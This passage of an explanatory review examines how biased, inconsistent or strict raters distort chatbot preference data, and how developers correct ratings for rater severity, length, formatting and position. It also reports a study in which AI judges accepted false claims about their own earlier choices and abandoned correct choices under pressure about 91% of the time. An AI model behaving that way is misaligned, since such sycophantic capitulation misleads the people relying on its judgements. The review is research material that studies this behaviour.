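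Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But the participants and the original labelers were different people, who may have different tastes. Measuring stability requires asking the same person twice, as studies in the next section do.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu had 15 language models, most of them since replaced, choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the others in 4% to 33%. The models could reread their first reply, so they could correct the claim without any self-knowledge. When that reply gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. In another test, Wu told the models correctly what they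 had chosen but urged them to reconsider, and the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### Training on flipped labels

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by flipping the labels on a random share of about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

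One measure was the reward margin, or how much higher, on average, the model scores the preferred answer than the rejected one. Wu estimates that the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. The other measure was accuracy, or how often the preferred answer got the higher score. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

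The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this difference. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, A's share becomes

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

A's lead falls to ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49, about a third of what it was. But A still scores higher, and accuracy only counts which answer scores higher. A developer who checks only accuracy can therefore miss a large drop in the margin.

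The loss of margin may not matter much in itself. In the formula from the first section, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ). If every difference in reward halves, a developer can get the same result by halving the penalty λ too. Flipped labels do more harm when they change which answer scores higher. With 10% flipped, the smaller model changed its preference on 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the preferences must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

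Wu also tested the reward models by having them choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers. The model trained with half its labels wrong chose no better than random, but its own scores for the answers it chose still rose as it had more to choose from. This happens even if the scores mean nothing, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

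The result of this test can't be combined with the 91% figure for missed swaps, because missing a swap didn't flip a label. Random flips also only add noise, whereas a shared preference for confident answers could change which answers score higher even if far fewer than half the labels were wrong.

Some kinds of error did more damage than random flips. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. Wu argues that choice blindness would be most common on close pairs, but the evidence comes from the AI judges, not the human annotators.

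### When people report their reasons accurately

People can sometimes describe their own choices very well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that earlier research underestimated this ability. They say this research wrongly assumed that everyone weighs an option's features in the same way, and mostly used small samples of undergraduates.

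In the researchers' own experiments, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, using models that allowed for common shortcuts, such as looking at a single feature.

The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report. Excluding everyone who used a single feature, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

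A person can also give an accurate report by guessing what influences most people. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job application and said how five details, such as the applicant's looks or a spilled cup of coffee, had affected their opinion of her. Outsiders who had never seen the application guessed these effects about as accurately as the women reported them. Both groups were accurate about the effects on judgements of her intelligence, but not about the effects on how much people liked her. However, accuracy was measured by correlations that each came from only five details, so the measure was very imprecise.

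Morris and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid only the observers for accuracy. The people who made the choices still gave more accurate reports, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Introspection is a plausible explanation, although people may also have relied on memories of past choices that the observers didn't have.

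These results are consistent with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues listed the features in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The influences were noticeable and plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such influences accurately. Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

A rater of AI answers has a harder task, because no table lists each answer's accuracy. The rater has to judge accuracy first, and bias can affect that judgment. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed far more errors in answers with an assertive tone. A rater could truthfully report giving accuracy the most weight without realising that the tone had made an answer seem accurate.

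Noticing a feature is also different from noticing its effect. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, so they could clearly recognise flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire. But that doesn't show whether they would know how much the flattery had changed their rating of the chatbot's advice.

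### What to ask raters and what to measure

Raters' reports are most useful for things that only the rater can know. Developers can ask what a rater took "helpful" to mean, which criteria they tried to apply, whether they were tired and whether they had checked the facts. Developers can also use reports to find things to test. For example, one annotator of Estonian texts suspected that scoring several subjective texts in a row had changed how they scored the next one. An admission of bias is worth investigating, but it may be wrong, so developers shouldn't automatically discard the rater's work.

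Developers should use raters' behaviour to measure the effects of position, order and the person or system asking for the score. They can do this by varying these factors at random and comparing the ratings. They should test length and tone the same way, even though raters can see both, because raters may not realise how these features affect their judgement of quality.

If a rater picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a developer needs that rater's votes on nearly 800 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Raters who share the bias can supply those votes between them, so developers can often establish that a group is biased without knowing which of its members are. To find out whether denials help identify the biased raters, a developer could ask every rater whether position affects their choices, then measure the position effect separately among those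 who say yes and those who say no. If the effect is about the same in both groups, asking raters won't help identify the biased ones.

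## How are scores corrected for strict, lenient and inconsistent raters?

Suppose a lenient rater gives system A's answers an average of 4.2 out of 5, and a strict rater gives system B's answers an average of 3.8. Both raters also scored some of the same answers, and the lenient rater's scores on those were 0.6 points higher on average. Subtracting that difference gives A an average of 3.6 on the strict rater's scale, which is lower than B's 3.8.

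This correction requires shared items, meaning answers that both raters have scored. Without them, higher scores could come from a more generous rater or a better system, and collecting more scores from each rater would not distinguish the two.

The raters also need to share enough items. If the gap between their scores for a single answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 shared answers give a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.05 around the estimated average gap of 0.6. That interval includes values below 0.4, where A would still be ahead. With 100 shared answers, the interval is about 0.4 to 0.8, which is just enough to put B ahead.

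In a large project, two raters can be linked through a third who shares items with each of them. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, planned such links for 11,143 crowdworkers and 50,070 social media comments. Each worker labelled 26 comments. Six came from a reference set that the researchers used throughout the project. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four workers. Every batch also ranged from supportive to extremely hateful comments, so that no worker could look strict just because they had drawn a mild set.

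### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting a fixed 0.6 points works in the middle of a scale but not near its ends, because nobody can give more than a 5. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, makes the correction in log-odds instead. A facet is anything that affects the score, such as the rater or the criterion. For each step up the scale, the model has the form

ln(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = output quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for k

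Criterion difficulty accounts for differences between criteria, such as a high score being potentially harder to get for accuracy than for grammar. The threshold describes how hard it is to move from one score to the next, since raters may readily go from 3 to 4 but seldom from 4 to 5.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 has a threshold of 0.3. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so if he gives one of those two scores, the probability that he gives the 4 is about 62%. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is about 82%.

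A difference in leniency changes the score itself less near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a criterion difficulty of zero, replacing a rater with one who is a full unit more lenient can raise a middling answer's expected score from 3.0 to 3.9, but an excellent answer's only from 4.8 to 4.9.

Pairwise data, in which raters choose between two answers, need no correction for severity because a strict rater marks both answers down equally. Inconsistent raters can still make these data less reliable.

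### Estimating and checking the model

Software estimates all the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds together by searching for the values that make the recorded scores most probable. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity would not change any prediction, so the analyst must fix a zero point, for example by setting the average severity to zero. Each rater's severity is then relative to the other raters, so if all the raters are too generous by the same amount, the model doesn't correct for it.

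The next step is to compare each score with the one the model expects. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,600 machine-written news summaries, which three experts and five crowdworkers had scored from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.89 points. Dividing each error by the size the model predicted for it gave values with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.015, close to the 0 and 1 expected from a well-fitting model. Separation reliability, which measures how well the model distinguishes good summaries from bad ones relative to its uncertainty, was 0.86 out of 1.

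Analysts run the same check on each rater. If a rater's squared errors are much larger than the model predicts, the rater's scores are erratic, not just strict. Kennedy and colleagues used such fit statistics to remove poor raters. Cong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the badly fitting raters, and their main results held.

Correcting for severity does not make a careless rater's scores reliable. Cong and colleagues compared human estimates of summary quality with estimates from seven of the larger AI judges in their study. The rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the three experts. AI judges can also be wrong, but the difference suggests that the crowdworkers' ratings contained noise, or reflected a different idea of quality, that the correction could not remove.

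The thresholds need checking too, because each step up the scale should require more than the one before. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models answered the hate speech questions that Kennedy's team had written for people. The models' thresholds for the questions on violence, genocide and dehumanisation were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more hateful comment. This happened for violence even though the models agreed well on that question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. Human raters had also misused the five answers about genocide, and Kennedy's team had merged them into two.

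### Did the ranking of OpenAI's summarisers change?

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI published with its 2020 research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries were the outputs of 17 model configurations, all long obsolete, and two baselines: human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article.

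The study's version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can also detect raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Such a rater gives a 7 only to a very good summary and a 1 only to a very bad one, so his thresholds are far apart. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also avoided the ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the systems in three ways. By average score, a model called T5 came first, one trained on news summaries second, and one trained on human preferences third. A Rasch-type model without any terms for raters moved the preference-trained model up to second. Adding each rater's severity and personal thresholds changed the order more. The researchers explain that lenient raters had raised some systems' scores and harsh raters had lowered others'. The preference-trained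 model's scores, for example, came from severe raters, including rater 10.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The preference-trained model first moved up under a statistical model that ignores raters, so that change must come from converting scores into log-odds or from the rounding of averages that the conversion required. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of any article they were given, so a strict rater would have marked all 19 down, which should have had little effect on their order.

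Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each of the 19 systems, because a joint model could not be estimated. Each fit has its own zero point, so the estimates may not be on exactly the same scale. Some raters' estimated severity also varied between systems, partly because the samples were small. There is no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so we can't tell which ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

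The model may be more useful for finding raters who need help. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest reviewing raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile for severity or for use of the scale. In a large pool, this rule flags about 5% of raters even if all of them are doing well, so a supervisor should look at the flagged raters' work before retraining or dismissing anyone.

### When severity changes during the session

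The standard model gives a rater the same severity from the first item to the last. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026), severity can depend on the item the rater has just scored:

severity for this item = usual severity + c × quality of the previous item + error

Each rater has their own c. A positive c means the rater is stricter after a good item (a contrast effect), and a negative c means the rater is more generous after one (assimilation).

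The extended model also multiplies the right-hand side of the Rasch formula by a factor called discrimination, which measures how sharply scores separate good items from bad ones. Discrimination changes smoothly over the rating sequence, following a curve estimated from the data. For example, it might rise while raters warm up and fall when they tire.

Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on smell ratings from 100 people, sampled at random from a larger study. Each person had sniffed ten odours at home and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. Every set included the same two odours, which linked the raters, and the order varied between groups. Average discrimination rose from 0.86 at the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05, so people seem to have become better at telling the odours apart as they went along.

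The evidence for an effect of the previous odour is much weaker. Some raters had an estimated c with an absolute value above 1, which would be a strong effect, but their 95% intervals included zero. With only ten odours per person, the study had little data to estimate each c.

The researchers also compared models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new ratings (lower is better). A version of the Rasch model with fixed severities scored 11,159. Letting severity and difficulty vary from odour to odour lowered the score to 9,660, and adding the two sequence effects lowered it only slightly more, to 9,646. In these data, raters' individual reactions to particular odours mattered far more than the sequence effects.

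A second application is assessing health-care professionals' clinical performance. Neither application involves AI outputs, so it is unknown whether the extension would improve ratings of chatbot answers. To try it, a developer would have to record the order in which each rater saw the answers. Fitting the model took an average of 43 minutes, and the smell data contained only 1,000 rater-odour pairs, so a dataset with hundreds of thousands of ratings would need a faster method.

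### Raters who contradict themselves

Correcting for severity assumes that a rater applies a consistent standard, even if a harsh one. One rater scored the same "Hello" exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, so there is no stable severity to subtract.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. A few people with many consistent pairs probably lowered the overall figure, and a rater with only one or two pairs can easily reach 50% or 100%.

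In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the same rule marked 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) as inconsistent. This figure overstates the problem because in four of the seven pairs of requests it covers, one request was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be correct.

Removing highly inconsistent raters from the harm data changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests (see the first section). Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so a developer who repeats this exercise should use random removal as a baseline. The new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, and there was no independent measure of harm to check them against.

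The average rating from the more consistent half of the raters was over 13 points higher than that from the less consistent half, as described in the first section. The paper's summary also presents this gap as the effect of filtering. But if both halves supplied the same number of ratings, the overall average would lie midway between them, and removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

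The researchers did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better, and they call this an open question. They also found that age, politics and other traits hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent. Developers therefore can't screen out inconsistent raters during recruitment and have to include repeated items in the rating tasks to identify them.

### Weighting votes by reliability

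A developer can give unreliable raters less weight instead of removing them. For pairwise choices, one way is to add a reliability w for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(a − b)))

A rater with a w of 0 chooses at random, so his votes provide no information about the answers. A rater with a high w nearly always picks the answer with the higher score.

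The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater picks the better answer 90% of the time and five others do so 60% of the time. The careful rater chooses A and the other five choose B. If their errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)⁵ = 9 / 7.6 = 1.2

A is therefore slightly more likely to be the better answer, although it lost the vote by five to one.

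It is hard to tell which raters are reliable. A common method scores each rater by how often they agree with the majority, recounts the votes using those scores as weights, and repeats both steps with the new result until the weights settle. This works if raters differ only in how careful they are. If most of them share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, the method gives them high weights and gives low weights to the few who checked the facts.

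This correction can also treat a minority taste as carelessness. Suppose a fifth of the raters prefer paragraphs and the rest prefer lists. Because of this, the two groups favour different answers on half the pairs, and they favour the same answer on the rest. Each rater follows their own preference 90% of the time. Raters in the minority then choose the majority's favourite on 90% of the pairs where the groups agree and 10% of the pairs where they differ, or 50% overall. Random clicking would produce the same rate, so their votes get no weight.

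A rater who follows their preference 90% of the time will make the same choice on a hidden repeat in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, whichever format they prefer. Repeats are therefore a fairer way to estimate reliability than agreement with other raters, although they can't detect a rater who misreads the question the same way every time.

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues describe a "perspectivist" approach to annotation, which models the differences between annotators instead of treating disagreement as error. Severity corrections can be criticized for treating disagreement as error too. If people targeted by a slur rate it as more hateful than other people do, a model that subtracts the difference treats their experience as measurement error. Kennedy's team call a rater's severity his "perspective" and argue that raters with different severities should be expected to disagree. Their model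 depends on each rater being consistent with himself.

Even a filter based on consistency can favour one point of view. The inconsistent raters in the harm data tended to give lower harm scores, so removing them produces a stricter dataset. Some may have been careless, while others may have applied a permissive view unevenly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a Bradley-Terry model could include a term for each rater, but object that one number can't separate people who have no opinion from people whose opinion depends on the wording. They would exclude people with no opinion or give them less weight, and improve the question for people whose opinion depends on the wording.

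Before filtering out raters, a developer can compare those who would be removed with the rest by country, language and the kinds of answer they preferred. If the two groups differ, the developer can train one reward model with the first group's ratings and one without them to see whether the filter changes what the chatbot learns.

### Calibrating many ratings with a few

None of these methods removes a bias that all the raters share, such as politeness towards a chatbot that asks them to rate it. To correct a shared bias, a developer needs ratings collected in another way. The developer can collect far fewer of these than the original ratings if it chooses the conversations at random.

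Suppose 50,000 users rate their chats when the chatbot asks, and the average is 4.3 out of 5. The company picks 400 of these chats at random and has outside raters score them. In this sample, the users' scores are 0.4 points higher on average than the outsiders'. The corrected average for all 50,000 is

4.3 − 0.4 = 3.9

If the gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from chat to chat, the correction has a standard error of 1.2 / √400 = 0.06, and the 95% interval for the corrected average is about 3.8 to 4.0.

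To compare systems, the company needs a sample of outsiders' ratings for each one. Suppose A averages 4.4 in the chat window and B averages 4.3, but users rate A 0.6 higher than outsiders do and B only 0.3 higher. The corrected scores are 3.8 for A and 4.0 for B, so B is ahead. Subtracting the average gap from both scores would have left A ahead.

The users' scores add useful information only if they rise and fall with the outsiders' scores. Suppose both sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of r. The subtraction above then gives a result with 2(1 − r) times the variance of a simple average of the 400 outside ratings. Svikhnushina and Pu found a correlation of 0.32 between participants' and outsiders' ratings of the same conversation, which would make the variance 1.36 times as large. At that correlation, the company would get a more precise answer by averaging the 400 outside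 ratings and ignoring the users' 50,000 scores.

Multiplying the users' scores by r before applying the correction can do slightly better, making the variance 1 − r² times that of the outside ratings alone. With an r of 0.32, the estimate from 400 outside ratings is then as precise as one from about 446 outside ratings alone, and with an r of 0.8 it would be as precise as one from about 1,100.

Calibration also depends on several assumptions:

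- The outside rating measures the target. If the company wants to know whether users enjoyed the chat, the correction replaces the right people's answers with a stranger's guess.
- The sample is random. If staff pick interesting or problematic chats, the gap they find will not apply to the rest. A sample of rated chats also reveals nothing about users who never gave a score.
- The gap stays the same. A new model, a new group of users or a different wording of the request can change it.

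The closest published test of this kind of calibration used AI judges rather than users. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges would have seemed nearly interchangeable to a company that looked only at correlations.

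Sunkavalli used essays with human scores to correct each judge, and found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error this method can remove. In the worst case, the correction reduced the rate at which essays were wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The judges still disagreed about particular essays. Correcting users' ratings has the same limit. Subtracting an average gap of 0.4 corrects the overall score, but a polite user's 5 and a blunt user's 3 are still two points apart.

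Replacing a judge with another version shifted scores by up to 133 points, so a correction calculated for the old version would have been wrong for the new one. Sunkavalli could detect four of the five shifts in the study by rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions. Detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100 essays.

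## How are preference data corrected for length, style and position?

Correcting for how harshly each rater scores doesn't remove preferences that raters share, such as a liking for lists. Developers can correct for these when they collect ratings, prepare the dataset, build the reward model or calculate a ranking. Corrections after the ratings are collected are cheaper because they need no new ratings, but they depend more on assumptions about how people would have voted if the answers had looked different.

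### While collecting ratings

Position is the easiest bias to correct at this stage, because developers can show each answer first to half of the raters. A reward model's input normally doesn't include an answer's position on the screen, so with this balancing, a position effect only adds noise to the training data. If one system's answers always came first, the reward model would learn to favour that system's style.

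Length is harder to balance. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) modified AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. Instead of one fixed reference for each instruction, the modified test uses a reference about as long as the model's answer. Training on preferences raised the win rates of the Tulu 2 family of models on both tests, but more on the original, so part of the gain on the original came from longer answers.

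Matching lengths also changes what the test measures, because the test no longer penalizes answers for being too long. If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question in 800 words, the judge compares that answer with another 800-word answer.

Developers can also change the instructions and ask for separate scores on qualities such as truthfulness before asking for an overall preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares two datasets labelled by GPT-4. In the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the rejected ones contained bold type. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored four qualities first, the figures were 3.2% and 2.6%. But in both datasets lists were about 1.24 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, and the answers came from different models. The comparison is weak evidence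 that separate scores help, and it comes from an AI judge rather than people.

### In the dataset

A developer who already has the ratings might delete every pair that contains the unwanted feature. Zhang and colleagues did this with bold type and lists in UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the remaining pairs. They tested it on 200 pairs for each feature, where the two answers differed only in that formatting. The model scored the version with lists higher in 51.0% of pairs and the version with bold type higher in 57.5%, so a slight bias toward bold seems to have remained. The researchers also warn that deleting so much data makes the reward model less capable.

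*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Hou and colleagues (2024) that groups pairs of answers by their difference in length, then balances each group so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. If the longer answer won 600 pairs in a group and lost 400, a developer could drop 200 of the wins or give each win two thirds of the weight. Length then no longer predicts the winner within the group, even if the longer answer really was better in all 600 pairs it won.

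Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose rewritten answers appear in an earlier section, added pairs instead of removing them. They call the method counterfactual data augmentation, and it has four steps:

1. They labelled the answers in the reward models' original training data for a feature, such as jargon, and selected pairs in which neither answer had it.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature.
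3. The researchers paired the rewritten loser with the original winner, which they still labelled as better.
4. They trained the existing reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

On average, the extra training reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of the test pairs to 32.5%, but the results differed greatly between features.

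| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method made the reward models worse on lists and flattery because it overcorrected. Before the extra training, the models favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less. But the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the models learn to penalize it rather than ignore it. Developers should therefore check that a reward model favors a feature more than people do before training it to favor that feature less.

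When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models against length, jargon and vagueness together, the share of pairs in which the models chose the padded answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human share. The share in which they chose the jargon-heavy answer fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human share. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, fell by only about 0.9%.

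Adding a few pairs can greatly reduce or increase a model's bias. Zhang and colleagues added about 500 pairs in which the answer with bold type won, which made up 0.7% of the training data. The model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised its preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to reduce several biases other than formatting. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

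### In the reward model

The simplest correction to a reward model is to subtract a length penalty from its scores. At 0.001 points per character, for example, an answer loses one point for every 1,000 extra characters. The effect depends on the model's scale, which varies between reward models. If a model's scores typically differ by 50 points, one point hardly matters, but if they differ by half a point, the shorter answer will nearly always win. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the same penalty improved most models' rankings of chatbots, made one model's worse in some comparisons, and had no effect on another's.

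Another approach is to give the reward model a separate output for length. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one output to follow length and a second to be uncorrelated with it. A developer then trains the chatbot with only the second output. According to Huang and colleagues, this reduced the correlation between reward and length to zero. Zero is the right target only if longer answers are no better on average.

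Huang and colleagues' own method, post-hoc reward calibration, corrects the scores of a finished reward model without further training or human ratings:

1. The reward model scores a large batch of answers, and the developer records each answer's length.
2. For each answer, the developer estimates the reward that is typical for its length. The simple version averages the rewards of answers of similar length.
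3. The developer subtracts the typical reward from the answer's own reward.

Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and a reward of 5.0, while answer B has 800 characters and a reward of 4.2. If answers of about 2,000 characters have an average reward of 4.5 and those of about 800 have an average of 3.2, subtracting these averages gives corrected rewards of 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B ranks higher.

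The fuller version fits a straight line to the rewards of the answers closest in length, giving the closest the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from the line. Both versions assume that real quality doesn't depend on length in the batch as a whole, and that the bias changes gradually as answers get longer.

Across 33 reward models, the fuller version reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 2.93 points on average. The largest gain was 9.0 points, and the few models that got worse lost about one point at most. Applying a length penalty beforehand raised the average gain to 3.11 points.

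RewardBench favors corrections for length bias, because always picking the shorter answer would be right 60% of the time. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length bias gave a larger average gain (3.14 points) than subtracting the estimate itself. The same overcorrection could reduce accuracy on questions that need long answers.

Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to train chatbots. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and the chatbot learned to prefer the best answer to the worst. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with one of the two reward models. The win rate comes from a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, and the last column shows the average score on eight other tests.

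| Rewards used in training | Win rate (%) | Average characters | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.9 | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8 | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| With length penalty | 50.0 | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated | 51.4 | 1,867 | 61.9 |

Calibration kept answers short and avoided some of the damage to other abilities, but the simple penalty did almost as well. Calibration's advantage over the penalty was larger for Gemma 2 9B with the other reward model, where the win rate was 63.2% with the original rewards, 66.3% with the penalty and 70.5% with calibration. These win rates aren't independent evidence that shorter answers are better, because the test corrects for length. On the eight other tests, which don't correct for length, the chatbots did better with calibrated rewards than with the original ones, though still worse than before training.

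### In the final ranking

An analyst who only wants to rank systems can add length to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose system A wins 60% of its votes against B, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and a regression estimates that each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. The correction sets the length difference to zero:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − 0.3 = 0.405 − 0.3 = 0.105

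1 / (1 + exp(−0.105)) = 0.53

A would therefore win about 53% of the votes if the answers were equally long and length had exactly the estimated effect.

Dubois and colleagues applied this idea in 2024 to AlpacaEval, which had ranked models by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of a fixed model. The new version, length-controlled AlpacaEval, fits a regression with terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then removes the length term. The length term levels off, so a difference of three standard deviations counts only about 1.3 times as much as a difference of one. Without this limit, a few very long answers could dominate the estimate.

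To test how easily a model could manipulate the score, researchers told five models to answer briefly, normally or at length, and measured how much their win rates varied. Huang and colleagues report that the correction reduced this variation from 27.9% to 11.0%. The score's rank correlation with an early 2024 version of Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.927 to 0.975. Arena's human voters also favoured longer answers, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 had given length more weight than people did. The correlation with a larger ranking from August 2024 rose only from 0.944 to 0.953.

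Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group then running the site, calls it style control. It covers the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the models' scores after the correction. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each g is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their total and then rescales the result. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between two short answers. Before rescaling, 520 tokens against 500 gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33.

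LMSYS ran the regression with different sets of features and got these effects.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. The correction left the top model in first place but moved others many places in the ranking. The next table gives ranks for some of these models, all of which have since been replaced.

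| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

A move of one or two places in a ranking doesn't mean much. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the few votes whose removal would change a ranking most, and applied it to Chatbot Arena and similar platforms. They found that removing a handful of votes can be enough to change the order at the top.

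Style control now appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. The *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a site that tracks test results, labels the style-controlled ranking of 28 October 2026 the default view. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company returned its web search leaderboard to the formula without style control in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Arena has also published its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, with style control as one of the examples, so outsiders can try controlling for other features.

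### Does the correction remove merit?

Setting the length difference to zero is right only if the regression has measured the effect of length itself. Because each model has its own score in the regression, the estimated length effect comes largely from comparing a model's results when its answers were longer than usual, relative to its rivals', with its results when they were shorter. An answer may be longer than usual because the model worked through a difficult problem step by step. If voters reward the reasoning, the regression counts that as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says that solving it would require randomised trials.

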